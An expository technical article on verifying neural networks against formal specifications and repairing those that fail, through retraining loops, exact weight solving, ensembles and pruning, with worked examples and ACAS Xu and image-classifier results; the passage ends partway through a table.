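# Ensembles and Retraining as Repairs for Neural Networks That Violate Formal Specifications

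## Specifications, violations and what it would mean for several networks to cover each other

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set, even if the set is infinite. Testing can check only a finite sample of those inputs. The developer writes down a requirement, called a formal specification, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets it.

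Often the proof fails because the network violates the specification. Repair means changing or extending the network so that it meets the specification while still doing its job elsewhere. Most repair methods alter a single network, by training it further or by adjusting its weights directly. Another approach combines several imperfect networks into an ensemble, in the hope that where one violates the specification, another does not. How well this works depends on where each network fails and on how the ensemble produces its output.

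### ReLU networks and input-output specifications

A feedforward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Verification research has concentrated on the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hidden layer i computes v_i = ReLU(W_i v_(i−1) + b_i), where the matrix W_i holds the layer's weights and the vector b_i holds its biases. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. A neuron is active when its sum, including the bias, is positive, and inactive when it outputs zero. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network computes a single linear function, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear.

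Two hidden neurons are enough for an example that can carry most of the later argument:

N(x) = 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x).

For positive x, only the first neuron is active and the output is 2x. For negative x, only the second is active and the output is −2x. So N(x) is 2|x|. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) illustrated an early and influential verifier with a toy network that has the same equations, apart from the factor of 2.

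An input-output specification is a pair of sets (X, Y) that requires the output N(x) to lie in Y for every input x in X. In the example, let X be the interval [−1, 1] and let Y be all numbers up to 0.8. N violates this specification because N(0.7) = 1.4, so the input 0.7 is a counterexample. It is often useful to know by how much a network fails. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, use a satisfaction function, which maps the output to a number that is zero or positive exactly when the output lies in Y. In the example, 0.8 − y is such a function. Its value at x = 0.7 is −0.6, and its minimum over X is −1.2, at the two ends of the interval. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem, because the network satisfies the specification if and only if the minimum is not negative.

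### What a verifier can answer

A verifier returns one of three results: a proof that the network complies, a counterexample, or no verdict, because it timed out or its method was too coarse to decide. The field's annual competition scores verifiers on the same basis. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150.

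The third answer, "unknown", means that the verifier has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Suppose N were required to output at most 3. N meets this requirement, because its output never exceeds 2. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron can't prove it. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, which gives a range of 0 to 4 for N's output. This range extends above 3, and there is no counterexample to find, so the answer is "unknown". The range is too wide because the method ignores the fact that the two neurons are never positive together.

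Splitting the interval at zero completes the proof. On [0, 1] the second neuron outputs zero and the bound drops to 2, and the other half works the same way. This is a small example of branch and bound. The best tools of 2026 also split the problem into cases, but they use much tighter linear bounds than these ranges and compute them on graphics processors.

Splitting on n ReLU neurons can produce up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive states. Katz and colleagues proved that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. In practice, most of the combinations can be ruled out early. On the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds determined the states of all the others.

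A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer. (Boetius and colleagues instead apply both words to the search for counterexamples, and reserve "falsifier" for a tool that can find counterexamples but may miss some.) The range-tracking method above is sound but incomplete. Two minor entrants in the 2026 competition fell short in different ways. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, settled 92 of the 186 problems on the aircraft benchmark and left the rest open. SobolBox settled 157 without a wrong answer, but its "proofs" rely on sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". SuperSimple's results are more useful for a repair, although there are fewer of them, because a certificate, meaning a sound proof that a network complies on a stated set of inputs, has to rule out violations at inputs that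 sampling would miss.

A verification method that is sound in theory can also give wrong results when implemented in software. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track returned at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool produced 955 of these results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. But the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, also produced one, on a benchmark of networks with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

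A counterexample is safer to rely on than a proof, because anyone can check it by running the network once. Proofs currently have to be taken on trust, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but a computer evaluates it with rounding. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding error in their own tool and corrected for it, but said that this "does not guarantee soundness". In 2026 the competition's organisers ran every submitted counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the claimed violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Rounding matters little well inside a region where a network complies or fails, but close to the boundary, whether an input counts as a violation can depend on the software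 that runs the network.

### The aircraft benchmark and its property 2

Much of the work on repair uses the networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score, so a high score marks a poor option.

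Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, so only one network applies in any situation. They are therefore not an ensemble in the sense used here, which would consist of several versions of the same network.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. Property 2 applies when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that case, the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the highest of the five, meaning that carrying on must not rank as the worst option. This is a weak requirement, because a network can satisfy it and still advise a turn.

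Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks, proved it for one and found counterexamples for the other 35. They add that the violations were later judged acceptable, because the networks lean strongly towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. So a violation is a mismatch between a network and a written requirement, and sometimes the requirement should be reconsidered. Researchers still use property 2 as a standard exercise in repair, and it is convenient because so many networks violate it.

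Checking these networks used to be slow. In 2017 the Reluplex tool needed about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 of the networks, and it timed out on the other four. In the 2026 competition, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in the benchmark. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for 47. Most of the 47 presumably come from property 2, given the 35 already known in 2017. Checking whether a network of this size complies is therefore no longer the obstacle, but a faster verifier does not determine what to do about the 47 failures.

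### Two forms of local robustness

The other common requirement comes from image classification. A classifier is locally robust at an input if its prediction stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of it. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so no pixel value in an image changes by more than ε. Two different specifications are called local robustness, and the difference between them matters a good deal for ensembles.

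The input-output form starts from a labelled image. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) write it as a pair (X, Y), where X is the box of radius ε around the image and Y is the set of outputs that give the correct class c the highest score. Any single input in the box can be checked by itself, by running the network once and seeing whether c scores highest.

The relational form can be checked without knowing the correct class. In the version that Katz and colleagues use, the network must assign the same label to x and to every input within the given distance of x. They tested one of the aircraft networks at five arbitrary points. At the first point, they found that the advice changes within a radius of 0.05 and proved that it does not change within 0.025.

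For one network and one fixed x, the two forms are nearly the same, because the label the network gives x can serve as c. The only remaining difference is whether that label is right. The forms differ more once x is free to vary. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) points out that without a fixed reference point, a single run of the network can never reveal a violation, because a counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs with different classes. It also notes that the naive global version, which requires all nearby inputs to get the same class, forces the classifier to give the same answer to every input. Workable versions therefore permit a small change in the scores or make an exception near the boundary between classes.

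The relational and labelled forms also differ when there are several networks. Suppose one classifier predicts "stop sign" everywhere on a ball around x, and another predicts "speed limit" everywhere on the same ball. Both satisfy the relational form. An ensemble that uses the first network at some points of the ball and the second at others changes its prediction within the ball, so it violates the relational form even though both members satisfy it. This cannot happen with the labelled form, because any two networks that satisfy it at x both predict c throughout the ball.

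Verifiers have been slow to support relational specifications, which involve several runs of a network or several networks at once, partly because the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard file format, could not express them. Daggitt (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, adds that this version lacked a precise syntax and semantics, and that it left the meaning of the network to an outside model format whose definition is informal and keeps changing. The new version has a formal semantics and allows several networks in one specification. Two of the 2026 competition's aircraft benchmarks exist only in this format. One consists of 50 monotonicity requirements, which compare the outputs at two inputs, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

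### Violation sets and coverage

With an input-output specification, each input in X either passes or fails independently of the others. That makes it possible to collect the failures. The violation set of a network is the set of all inputs in X for which its output falls outside Y:

V(N) = { x in X : N(x) is not in Y }.

The network complies exactly when its violation set, the set of inputs on which it violates the specification, is empty. A relational specification has no violation set in this sense, since no single input violates it on its own.

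A counterexample is one member of the violation set and can give a poor idea of the set's extent. Muraro (2025), in *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods*, works through a network with one input x and two hidden neurons that computes 2 − max(0, 8 + 2x) + 5 max(0, −7 − 3x). The specification requires the output to be at most zero whenever the input is at most zero. One counterexample is x = −3, where the output is 10. In this case, a little algebra gives the whole violation set, which is every input below −41/17, or about −2.41.

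For a larger ReLU network with linear constraints, the violation set is a finite but possibly very large collection of flat-sided regions. Some tools, including the competition entrant NNV, can compute it exactly, but most verifiers stop at the first counterexample. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues show part of a real violation set by fixing three of the five inputs of one aircraft network and plotting its least advised action for each position of the intruder. The area that violates property 2 appears as a solid patch.

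For the running example, N(x) = 2|x| exceeds 0.8 wherever |x| is greater than 0.4. Its violation set has two parts, the inputs from −1 up to −0.4 and those from 0.4 up to 1 (the points ±0.4 themselves comply). Each part is the work of one neuron. Delete the first neuron and what remains is

A(x) = 2 ReLU(−x),

which is zero for all positive inputs and fails only below −0.4. Delete the second instead and the result is

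B(x) = 2 ReLU(x),

which fails only above 0.4. Deleting neurons does not in general divide a violation set so neatly, and it can create new violations; this network is simple enough that it works.

| Input x | N(x) | A(x) | B(x) | Which of A and B comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | B |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | both |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | both |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | A |

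A and B both violate the specification, but never on the same input, so their violation sets V(A) and V(B) have no element in common. They therefore cover each other, meaning that for every input in X at least one of them complies. A larger ensemble has coverage if no input lies in all of its members' violation sets, so two members may fail on the same input as long as another complies there. An input on which every member fails is a common violation, and a single one is enough to rule out coverage. For example, A and N do not cover each other, because N also fails on every input where A fails.

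Whether networks cover each other depends more on where they fail than on how often. A and B each fail on 30 per cent of the interval and still cover each other, whereas two networks that each fail on one input in a million do not if they fail on the same input. A test sample in which no input makes every member fail is encouraging, but coverage is a claim about all of X, so it needs a proof, as compliance does.

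### From coverage to a compliant answer

An ensemble also needs a combination rule, a fixed procedure that turns the members' outputs into one output. Coverage means that at least one member gives a compliant answer, but the rule may not select it.

A and B show that the same members, with the same coverage, can form an ensemble that complies fully or one that does no better than N, depending on the rule that combines their outputs. If the rule returns the larger output, the ensemble always outputs 2|x|, because one of the two outputs is always zero. This makes the ensemble identical to N, with all of N's violations. If the rule returns the smaller output, the ensemble outputs zero on the whole interval and complies everywhere.

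The second rule is a poor repair because it complies by discarding everything that N computed, including the outputs for x between −0.4 and 0.4, where nothing was wrong. Boetius and colleagues treat good performance on the original task as the second goal of repair, after compliance, and coverage does not measure that performance. At x = 0.3, for example, both members comply, but only B reproduces N's answer of 0.6.

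How useful coverage is depends largely on what the rule can check while the system is running. Property 2 is easy to check because the distance and the speeds are inputs to the network, and comparing five scores is quick. If several versions of an aircraft network covered each other on property 2, a rule could run them all and return the first set of scores that passes, and coverage would guarantee that there always is one. (When Y is as simple as "at most 0.8", one could instead cap N's output at 0.8 and do without the ensemble.) The labelled form of local robustness can't be checked this way, because Y depends on the correct class of the image, which is what the classifier is used to find. Even if two image classifiers cover each other perfectly around a labelled test image, a rule that sees only their outputs cannot tell which of them is right when they disagree.

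## Repairing a single network by retraining or by exact weight changes

A developer whose network fails verification will usually try to repair it before building an ensemble. One method is to retrain the network on the counterexamples the verifier finds. This can be applied to almost any network, but it may never finish. Another method is to treat some of the weights as unknowns and solve for values that satisfy the specification. This gives a definite answer, but only to a restricted version of the problem.

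Retraining and exact weight changes are both compromises, because repair is harder in principle than verification. A repair tool has to find weights with which the network meets the specification on every input in X, so checking each candidate is itself a verification problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the version in which the tool may change at most k parameters. If the changed parameters must come from a finite grid of values, the problem lies in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above NP. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty, but the paper conjectures that repair is also among the hardest problems in the class.

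### One turn of the loop

The retraining loop alternates verification with training. The running example, N(x) = 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), must output at most 0.8 on [−1, 1]. If the verifier returns the counterexample x = 0.9, where the output is 1.8, training needs a target for that input. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) use the allowed output nearest to the actual one, which they find by minimising the squared change s², subject here to 1.8 + s ≤ 0.8. The solution is s = −1, so the target is 0.8. A target of −50 would also comply, but it would needlessly lower the outputs at neighbouring inputs. The loop then adds the pair (0.9, 0.8) to the training data, retrains the network and verifies the result.

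One round of retraining is rarely enough. Suppose training changes only a, the first neuron's output weight, which starts at 2. To fit the new pair exactly, a must fall to about 0.889. The network then outputs 0.889 at x = 1, which is still too high, so the verifier returns that input and the pair (1, 0.8) joins the training data. No value of a fits both pairs, and the least-squares value is about 0.84. Adding more copies of the second pair brings a closer to 0.8 but never down to it, because the first pair still raises the least-squares value slightly.

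The problem arises because the targets lie on the edge of the allowed set. If both targets were 0.75, the compromise would be about 0.79, and the positive half of the interval would comply. Zavatteri and colleagues sample extra points around each corrected one and keep only those that satisfy the property. They do this to speed up training, but it also places targets inside the allowed set.

SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, retrains without targets. It keeps the original training loss and adds a penalty for each counterexample, equal to a weight μ times the size of the violation. At x = 1 the penalty is μ · max(0, a − 0.8). The penalty is zero once the output is allowed, so training can settle on any compliant value. μ starts at 1, and SpecRepair doubles it after each round of training that fails to remove the counterexample.

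The penalty can hold a at exactly 0.8. Suppose the ordinary training data contain the pair (0.3, 0.6), whose squared error pulls a back towards 2. At a = 0.8 this pull has strength 0.216, so any μ above 0.216 outweighs it.

But the repaired network outputs 0.24 at x = 0.3, where N's output of 0.6 was acceptable. The ideal repair would match N for x between −0.4 and 0.4 and output 0.8 elsewhere. That function has three bends, and each neuron in a single hidden layer supplies only one, so the network needs three neurons to compute it but has only two. Some of the accuracy lost in repair is therefore due to the network's size, and more training can't recover it.

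### SpecRepair on aircraft and images

A complete verifier is slow, so SpecRepair first looks for counterexamples with a global optimiser. The optimiser searches for the worst violation instead of stopping at the first, because Bauer-Marquart and colleagues found that severe counterexamples led to more successful repairs. SpecRepair calls a verifier only when the optimiser finds nothing, and one call is typically enough.

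The 2021 tests of SpecRepair covered 36 repair tasks from ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours each. In 33 tasks the network had to satisfy property 2, and the other three required property 7, property 8 and a combination of five properties, respectively. The original training data are not public, so SpecRepair trained on samples of the original network's behaviour. "Accuracy" here therefore means how often the repaired network agrees with the original.

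SpecRepair repaired 28 of the 33 networks that violated property 2, with a median agreement of 99.5 per cent. One repaired network had a reported agreement of only 14.5 per cent, although its scores moved no further than those of the others. This figure may be a misprint, or it may be real, because a tiny shift can change the advice wherever two scores are nearly equal. SpecRepair repaired no networks in the other three tasks. It ran out of time on property 8 and on the combination, and the verifier could not decide property 7.

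Among the rival tools, nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It succeeded in 29 tasks and was much faster, but its repaired networks disagreed with the originals on about one input in eight. DL2 adds logical constraints to the training loss but doesn't use a verifier during training, and only three of its networks complied. A fourth tool, which uses a verifier to compute the smallest weight change that would repair the network, always timed out.

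Each image task was to make a classifier locally robust, in the labelled form, within a radius of 0.03. On a network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 tasks that involved a single image. Test accuracy fell from 97.8 per cent before repair to a median of 96.0 per cent afterwards. With ten images at once, SpecRepair still succeeded every time, but the median fell to 93.1 per cent. With 25 images, it succeeded in three tasks out of four. Nearly two points of accuracy is a large loss for robustness around one image if the aim is robustness across a test set of thousands.

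On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 networks. DL2 repaired all 100, but its repaired networks were less accurate than SpecRepair's. The repaired networks were more accurate than the original, which scored only 58.6 per cent, presumably because the original had room to improve with further training.

### Building a compliant network from corrected data

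Zavatteri and colleagues start each iteration of their loop from random weights and carry over only the growing set of training data. They call the process synthesis, after a method for generating computer programs that alternates between proposing a candidate and checking it.

Zavatteri and colleagues tested the loop on a household robot. Its network, trained on human ratings, takes 28 facts about a room and scores how appropriate each of eight actions would be. The first rule is that mopping the floor must be the least appropriate action when a child is within 0.6 metres. They tried five network shapes with three learning rates each, and all 15 runs ended with a certified network after 16 to 65 turns of the loop. The error on test data barely changed. This is encouraging because about 1.5 per cent of the original data broke the rule, so the loop had to override some of the human ratings.

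The second rule is relational and requires that mopping near a person never score higher than mopping near an animal, whatever the two scenes look like. A counterexample is a pair of scenes, and the nearest correction moves both scores to their midpoint, so scores of 0.7 and 0.5 both become 0.6. Twelve of the 15 runs finished within 11 turns. The other three took 62, 97 and 136 turns, and the longest lasted more than 14 hours and raised the test error from 0.06 to 0.161. A network of the same shape, trained with a higher learning rate, had needed nine turns, so the outcome can depend heavily on training settings unrelated to the specification.

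Training took longer than verification in all but one of the 30 runs. At this size a faster verifier would save little time.

Muraro applied the same kind of correction to HorizontalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. HorizontalCAS consists of 40 networks, each with three inputs (the distance and two angles) and five hidden layers that narrow from 128 neurons to 8. Muraro kept the trained weights and, in each attempt, added ten new points for every counterexample and trained the network for one more pass over the data. Every network eventually satisfied each requirement that applied to it. The table gives averages for four of the experiments.

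| Requirement | Networks | Attempts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong right if a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 40 | 11.1 | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Strong left for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 8 | 44.4 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Strong right for a nearby intruder, even after "weak left" | 8 | 45.1 | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Six properties together | 40 | 13.9 | 98.9% | 97.6% |

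(Muraro's text describes the last loss as 0.0129 percentage points, but the thesis's own tables show that this is a fraction, equal to 1.29 points.)

The properties in the two middle rows took about four times as many attempts as the first because they contradict what the networks had learned from the original decision table. The six properties in the last row took only slightly more attempts than the first property alone, because each turn added corrected points for every property that failed. Some bad results are not visible in the averages. In the six-property experiment, one network fell from 99.5 to 91.4 per cent.

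These requirements also cover only a very small part of the input space. The first applies only when the intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away and its heading lies within a range of about 0.3 degrees. Enforcing a property that covered more of the space could well have greater drawbacks.

### When the loop is certain to stop

None of these experiments shows that the loop must end. Boetius and colleagues mathematically studied whether it ends when each round of training finds the best weights that satisfy all the counterexamples so far. If this version of the loop stops, the result is also the best solution to the whole repair problem. Whether it stops depends on the model, the input set and which counterexamples the verifier returns.

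| Model | Input set X | Counterexamples | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear specification | Box | Worst violation, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst violation | No |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst violation | Unknown |
| Any of these | Any | Any violation | No |

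The proof for linear models uses the fact that a linear function on a flat-sided region takes its lowest value at a corner, so a worst violation can always be found at one. There are finitely many corners, and the loop never has to return to one it has dealt with, so it must eventually end. This argument fails for neural networks because the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and moves when the weights change. Whether the loop always ends for neural networks is therefore unknown, and this case matters most because it includes ACAS Xu and local robustness.

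The last row of the table is based on a simple example. A model computes θ − x and must never output a negative number for x between 0 and 1, which requires θ to be at least 1. The loop starts at θ = 0 and raises θ just enough to fix each counterexample. If the verifier returns x = 1, the repair finishes in one step. But the verifier could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. These are all valid counterexamples, but θ never gets past 1/2, so the loop never ends.

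This seems to be rare in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared a verifier that returns the worst violation with one that stops at the first it finds. Finding the worst violation took fewer iterations more often than not, but each iteration took longer, and stopping at the first violation usually finished sooner on both the ACAS Xu and the MNIST networks. On MNIST, starting with a fast search that can miss counterexamples saved even more time. Zavatteri and colleagues only sketch an argument that their own loop stops with high probability if the network is large enough.

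A repair loop can also stop too early. Boetius and colleagues repaired 100 small linear models from a database index, for which a solver can directly find the best repair whenever one exists. At the tighter of two error limits, 72 per cent of the models complied after repair with the solver, compared with 58 per cent after repair with SpecRepair. SpecRepair therefore missed about a fifth of the models that could comply, even though linear models are the easiest case in the table. Its termination proof assumes perfect training, which gradient descent doesn't provide.

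### Keeping the properties that already held

Retraining can change every weight, so it may break a property that the network satisfied before. Suppose N must also output at least 0.6 for every x between 0.35 and 0.4. The original network satisfies this requirement, with outputs from 0.7 to 0.8. After repair reduces a to 0.8, the outputs there range from 0.28 to 0.32. A constant output of 0.7 would satisfy both requirements, but a loop that verifies only the first will report success even though the repaired network violates the second.

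The simplest protection is to verify every property on each pass of the loop. In Muraro's six-property experiment, all 40 networks satisfied one of the properties before any repair, but the loop still rechecked it each time. Muraro also limits the experiment to properties whose input sets don't overlap, so that no two can conflict on the same input. Without such a limit, the loop could alternate between two properties forever.

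Continual learning trains one network on a succession of tasks, and its usual problem is that new training erases old skills. Certified continual learning tries to preserve both the old skills and the existing proofs about the network during training. One way is to allow only weight changes that keep the old proofs valid.

This is possible because proofs usually have some slack. The earlier proof, which split the interval at zero to show that N never outputs more than 3, requires only that each hidden neuron outputs at most 1 and that neither output weight exceeds 3. Both output weights are currently 2, so training can move them anywhere up to 3 and the proof will still hold without another call to the verifier. If the hidden layer changes too, the method has to recompute the bounds.

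Each additional property narrows the range of permitted changes, so protection and repair can interfere with each other. Such a method also protects only properties that have already been proved, and it has to work alongside the retraining loop, which removes the violations.

### Solving for the weights

Exact repair uses a standard solver instead of training to find the new weights. This is difficult because changing a weight in one layer can also change which neurons are active in later layers, so the output is a complicated function of the weights. In 2021, Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur introduced PRDNN, a method that avoids this problem when only one layer is changed. It runs two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the output with the new weights, keeping the same neurons active.

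With the active neurons fixed, the output depends linearly on the new layer's weights. The requirement that the network comply at a given input therefore becomes a set of linear inequalities, and a linear program finds the smallest weight change that satisfies them all. This method, called point repair, applies to any finite list of inputs. To repair a whole region, or polytope, PRDNN divides it into pieces on which the same neurons are active throughout. On each piece the output is also linear in the input, so if the network complies at every corner, it complies everywhere in the piece.

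The running example needs only three corners. Write the output layer as a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(−x) + c, where N has a = b = 2 and c = 0. The pieces are [−1, 0] and [0, 1], and their corners are −1, 0 and 1. The constraints are

b + c ≤ 0.8, c ≤ 0.8, a + c ≤ 0.8.

Any solution complies on the entire interval, without a loop. If the program may change only a and b, the smallest change sets both to 0.8. If it may also change c, and minimises the total change, it leaves a and b alone and sets c to −1.2. This halves the total change, from 2.4 to 1.2, but the output is now wrong by 1.2 at every input, compared with an average of 0.6 for the first solution. A small change to the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that minimise weight changes without using the training data.

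Solvers also tend to return solutions on the boundary of what the specification allows, where rounding can cause a violation. The value 0.8 becomes slightly larger when stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the repaired network then violates the specification by about a hundred-millionth. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and round afterwards. The certificate has to cover the rounded weights because the computer will use those.

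PRDNN's output is a pair of linked copies, which is no longer a standard network. Architecture-preserving repair, which Zhe Tao, Thakur and colleagues introduced in 2023 under the name APRNN, returns an ordinary network with the same layers as the original. It drops the second copy and instead adds constraints that keep each neuron active or inactive, as the case may be, at every corner of the region. (A related tool, REASSURE, leaves the weights alone and attaches a small patch to each faulty region.)

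This approach requires a great many constraints, because a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners and each extra dimension doubles the number. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* that APRNN needed a linear program with more than a billion coefficients for a region of this size. Solving it took over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory.

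In tests on MNIST, where the region allowed 16 pixels to vary, APRNN reduced accuracy by as much as 20 points. It repaired only eight of 36 ACAS Xu networks, even after the experimenters divided the input region into more than 500 pieces by hand. For the other 28, requiring every neuron to keep a fixed state probably left the solver with no acceptable weights, though a repair without that requirement might still have existed.

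### ProRepair and larger networks

Ma and colleagues attribute much of this lost accuracy to the choice of which layers to change. PRDNN and APRNN change the last few layers, which turn features into a decision, and a large change there disturbs the decision for every input. ProRepair, the tool by Ma and colleagues, changes only the earlier layers, which extract the features.

ProRepair starts from a counterexample's features, the numbers that the early layers pass to the final ones. It searches for a small box of feature values, close to the current ones, that the final layers provably map to allowed outputs. Then it trains the early layers until the counterexample's features fall inside the box. To repair a region of inputs, ProRepair next uses a verifier to try to prove that the whole region complies. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two along the input dimension that seems to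 matter most and looks for new counterexamples in each half. It continues until it has proved that every piece complies or has more than 10,000 pieces.

This method is closer to the retraining loop than to exact repair, because it uses gradient descent and can fail to finish. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which must approve the final network.

ProRepair repaired all 36 of the ACAS Xu networks, in 4.4 seconds on average. The comparison with SpecRepair, which repaired 28, isn't straightforward because Ma and colleagues used a stricter version of property 2, under which "clear of conflict" has to be the best option and not just avoid being the worst. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy even this version, and Ma and colleagues don't report how well the repaired networks agree with the originals. The result therefore shows that ProRepair can produce compliant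 networks quickly, but not that the networks would still be useful for avoiding collisions.

The largest networks on which Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair were ResNet18 and VGG16, standard image classifiers with 18 and 16 layers, and on these it did only point repair. They planted in each network a backdoor, a hidden trigger that causes misclassification, and required correct answers on 50 images containing the trigger. ProRepair succeeded every time, in about two seconds or less. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, lost the most accuracy, falling from 75.5 to 70.6 per cent. VGG16 lost about three points on the same dataset. APRNN and PRDNN also corrected the 50 images on VGG16, but they cut its accuracy from about 71 per cent to 16 per cent or less.

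The guarantee covers only those 50 images. Classification improved on many other images with the trigger too, but on VGG16 the share classified correctly ranged from 29 to 62 per cent, depending on the type of backdoor.

Repairs of whole input regions involved much smaller networks. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, ProRepair succeeded in all 50 tasks when 20 input values could vary and in 41 of 50 when 160 could. On MNIST, it succeeded in 49 of 50 tasks when all 784 pixels could vary, but each by no more than 0.001. SpecRepair's MNIST repairs had allowed changes 30 times as large, although on a network trained to be robust, which makes proofs easier. Ma and colleagues name the verifier as the main limit on ProRepair. Their tests support this, since none of the 160-value repairs succeeded with the crudest of the three verifiers.

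*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to a relational specification, which requires a classifier to give the same answer to any two people who differ only in protected attributes such as gender or age. Its tool, ProF, takes a list of people whom the network treats unfairly and considers all the variants of each person together. It first trains the early layers to give these variants similar features, then solves for the last layer's weights using bounds that hold for all the variants at once. Either answer is acceptable as long as every variant receives it, and a solver can express this either-or condition with integer variables.

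The proof applies only to the people on the list and their variants. The evidence for everyone else is statistical. Unfairness fell by about 96 per cent on average across the full datasets, compared with 71 per cent for the best earlier method.

### What an ensemble has to beat

A single network can be repaired if a network of that size can satisfy the specification and still do its job, if training or a solver can find the right weights, and if a verifier can confirm the result. Property 2 of ACAS Xu usually meets all three conditions. SpecRepair produced certified networks that almost always agreed with the originals, and today's verifiers handle networks of this size in seconds. This makes Property 2 a weak argument for using ensembles, because an ensemble of three versions would need three times the computation per decision if it ran them all, and would still need its own proof.

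The argument is stronger where repairing one network fails, takes too long, or lowers accuracy too much. SpecRepair could not satisfy five aircraft properties at once within three hours, and a digit-recognition network lost several points of accuracy when SpecRepair had to protect ten images. A developer may also lack permission to change the weights, or lack the training data needed to preserve accuracy.

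The partly repaired networks from an unfinished retraining loop may not make a useful ensemble, because they can fail on the same inputs. In the running example, as a falls from 2 to 0.889 and then to 0.84, the network violates the specification above x = 0.4, then above 0.9, then above about 0.95. Each violation set lies inside the previous one, so the earlier versions satisfy the specification only where the last one also does, and all three fail at x = 1. Networks that start from fresh random weights at each turn, as those of Zavatteri and colleagues do, may fail in more varied places, but they could still share a violation because they learn from much of the same data.

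## What pruning does to a network's compliance

Pruning removes weights or neurons from a trained network, usually to reduce its memory use and make it faster. Removing different parts each time can also produce several versions of one network with little computation. Developers normally retrain a network after pruning it to recover lost accuracy.

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, most often the ones already closest to zero. Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons and all their connections.

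Pruning can change a network's verification results in three ways. It may make the network easier to verify, so that a verifier finds a proof or a counterexample where it previously ran out of time. It may shrink the violation set. It may also make the network violate the specification on inputs where it used to comply. Either of the first two effects can produce more proofs even while new violations appear elsewhere, so the number of proofs alone doesn't show how pruning changed the violation set.

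### How deleting a neuron changes the violation set

In the running example, N(x) = 2 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x), deleting either neuron removed half of the violation set and created no new violations. The example network from Muraro's thesis behaves differently. It computes

M(x) = 2 − ReLU(8 + 2x) + 5 ReLU(−7 − 3x)

and must output at most 0 whenever x is at most 0. M fails below about −2.41. Deleting the second hidden neuron leaves C(x) = 2 − ReLU(8 + 2x), which fails only below −3. Deleting the first leaves D(x) = 2 + 5 ReLU(−7 − 3x), which never outputs less than 2 and so fails on every input.

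| Input x | M(x) | C(x) | D(x) | Which comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
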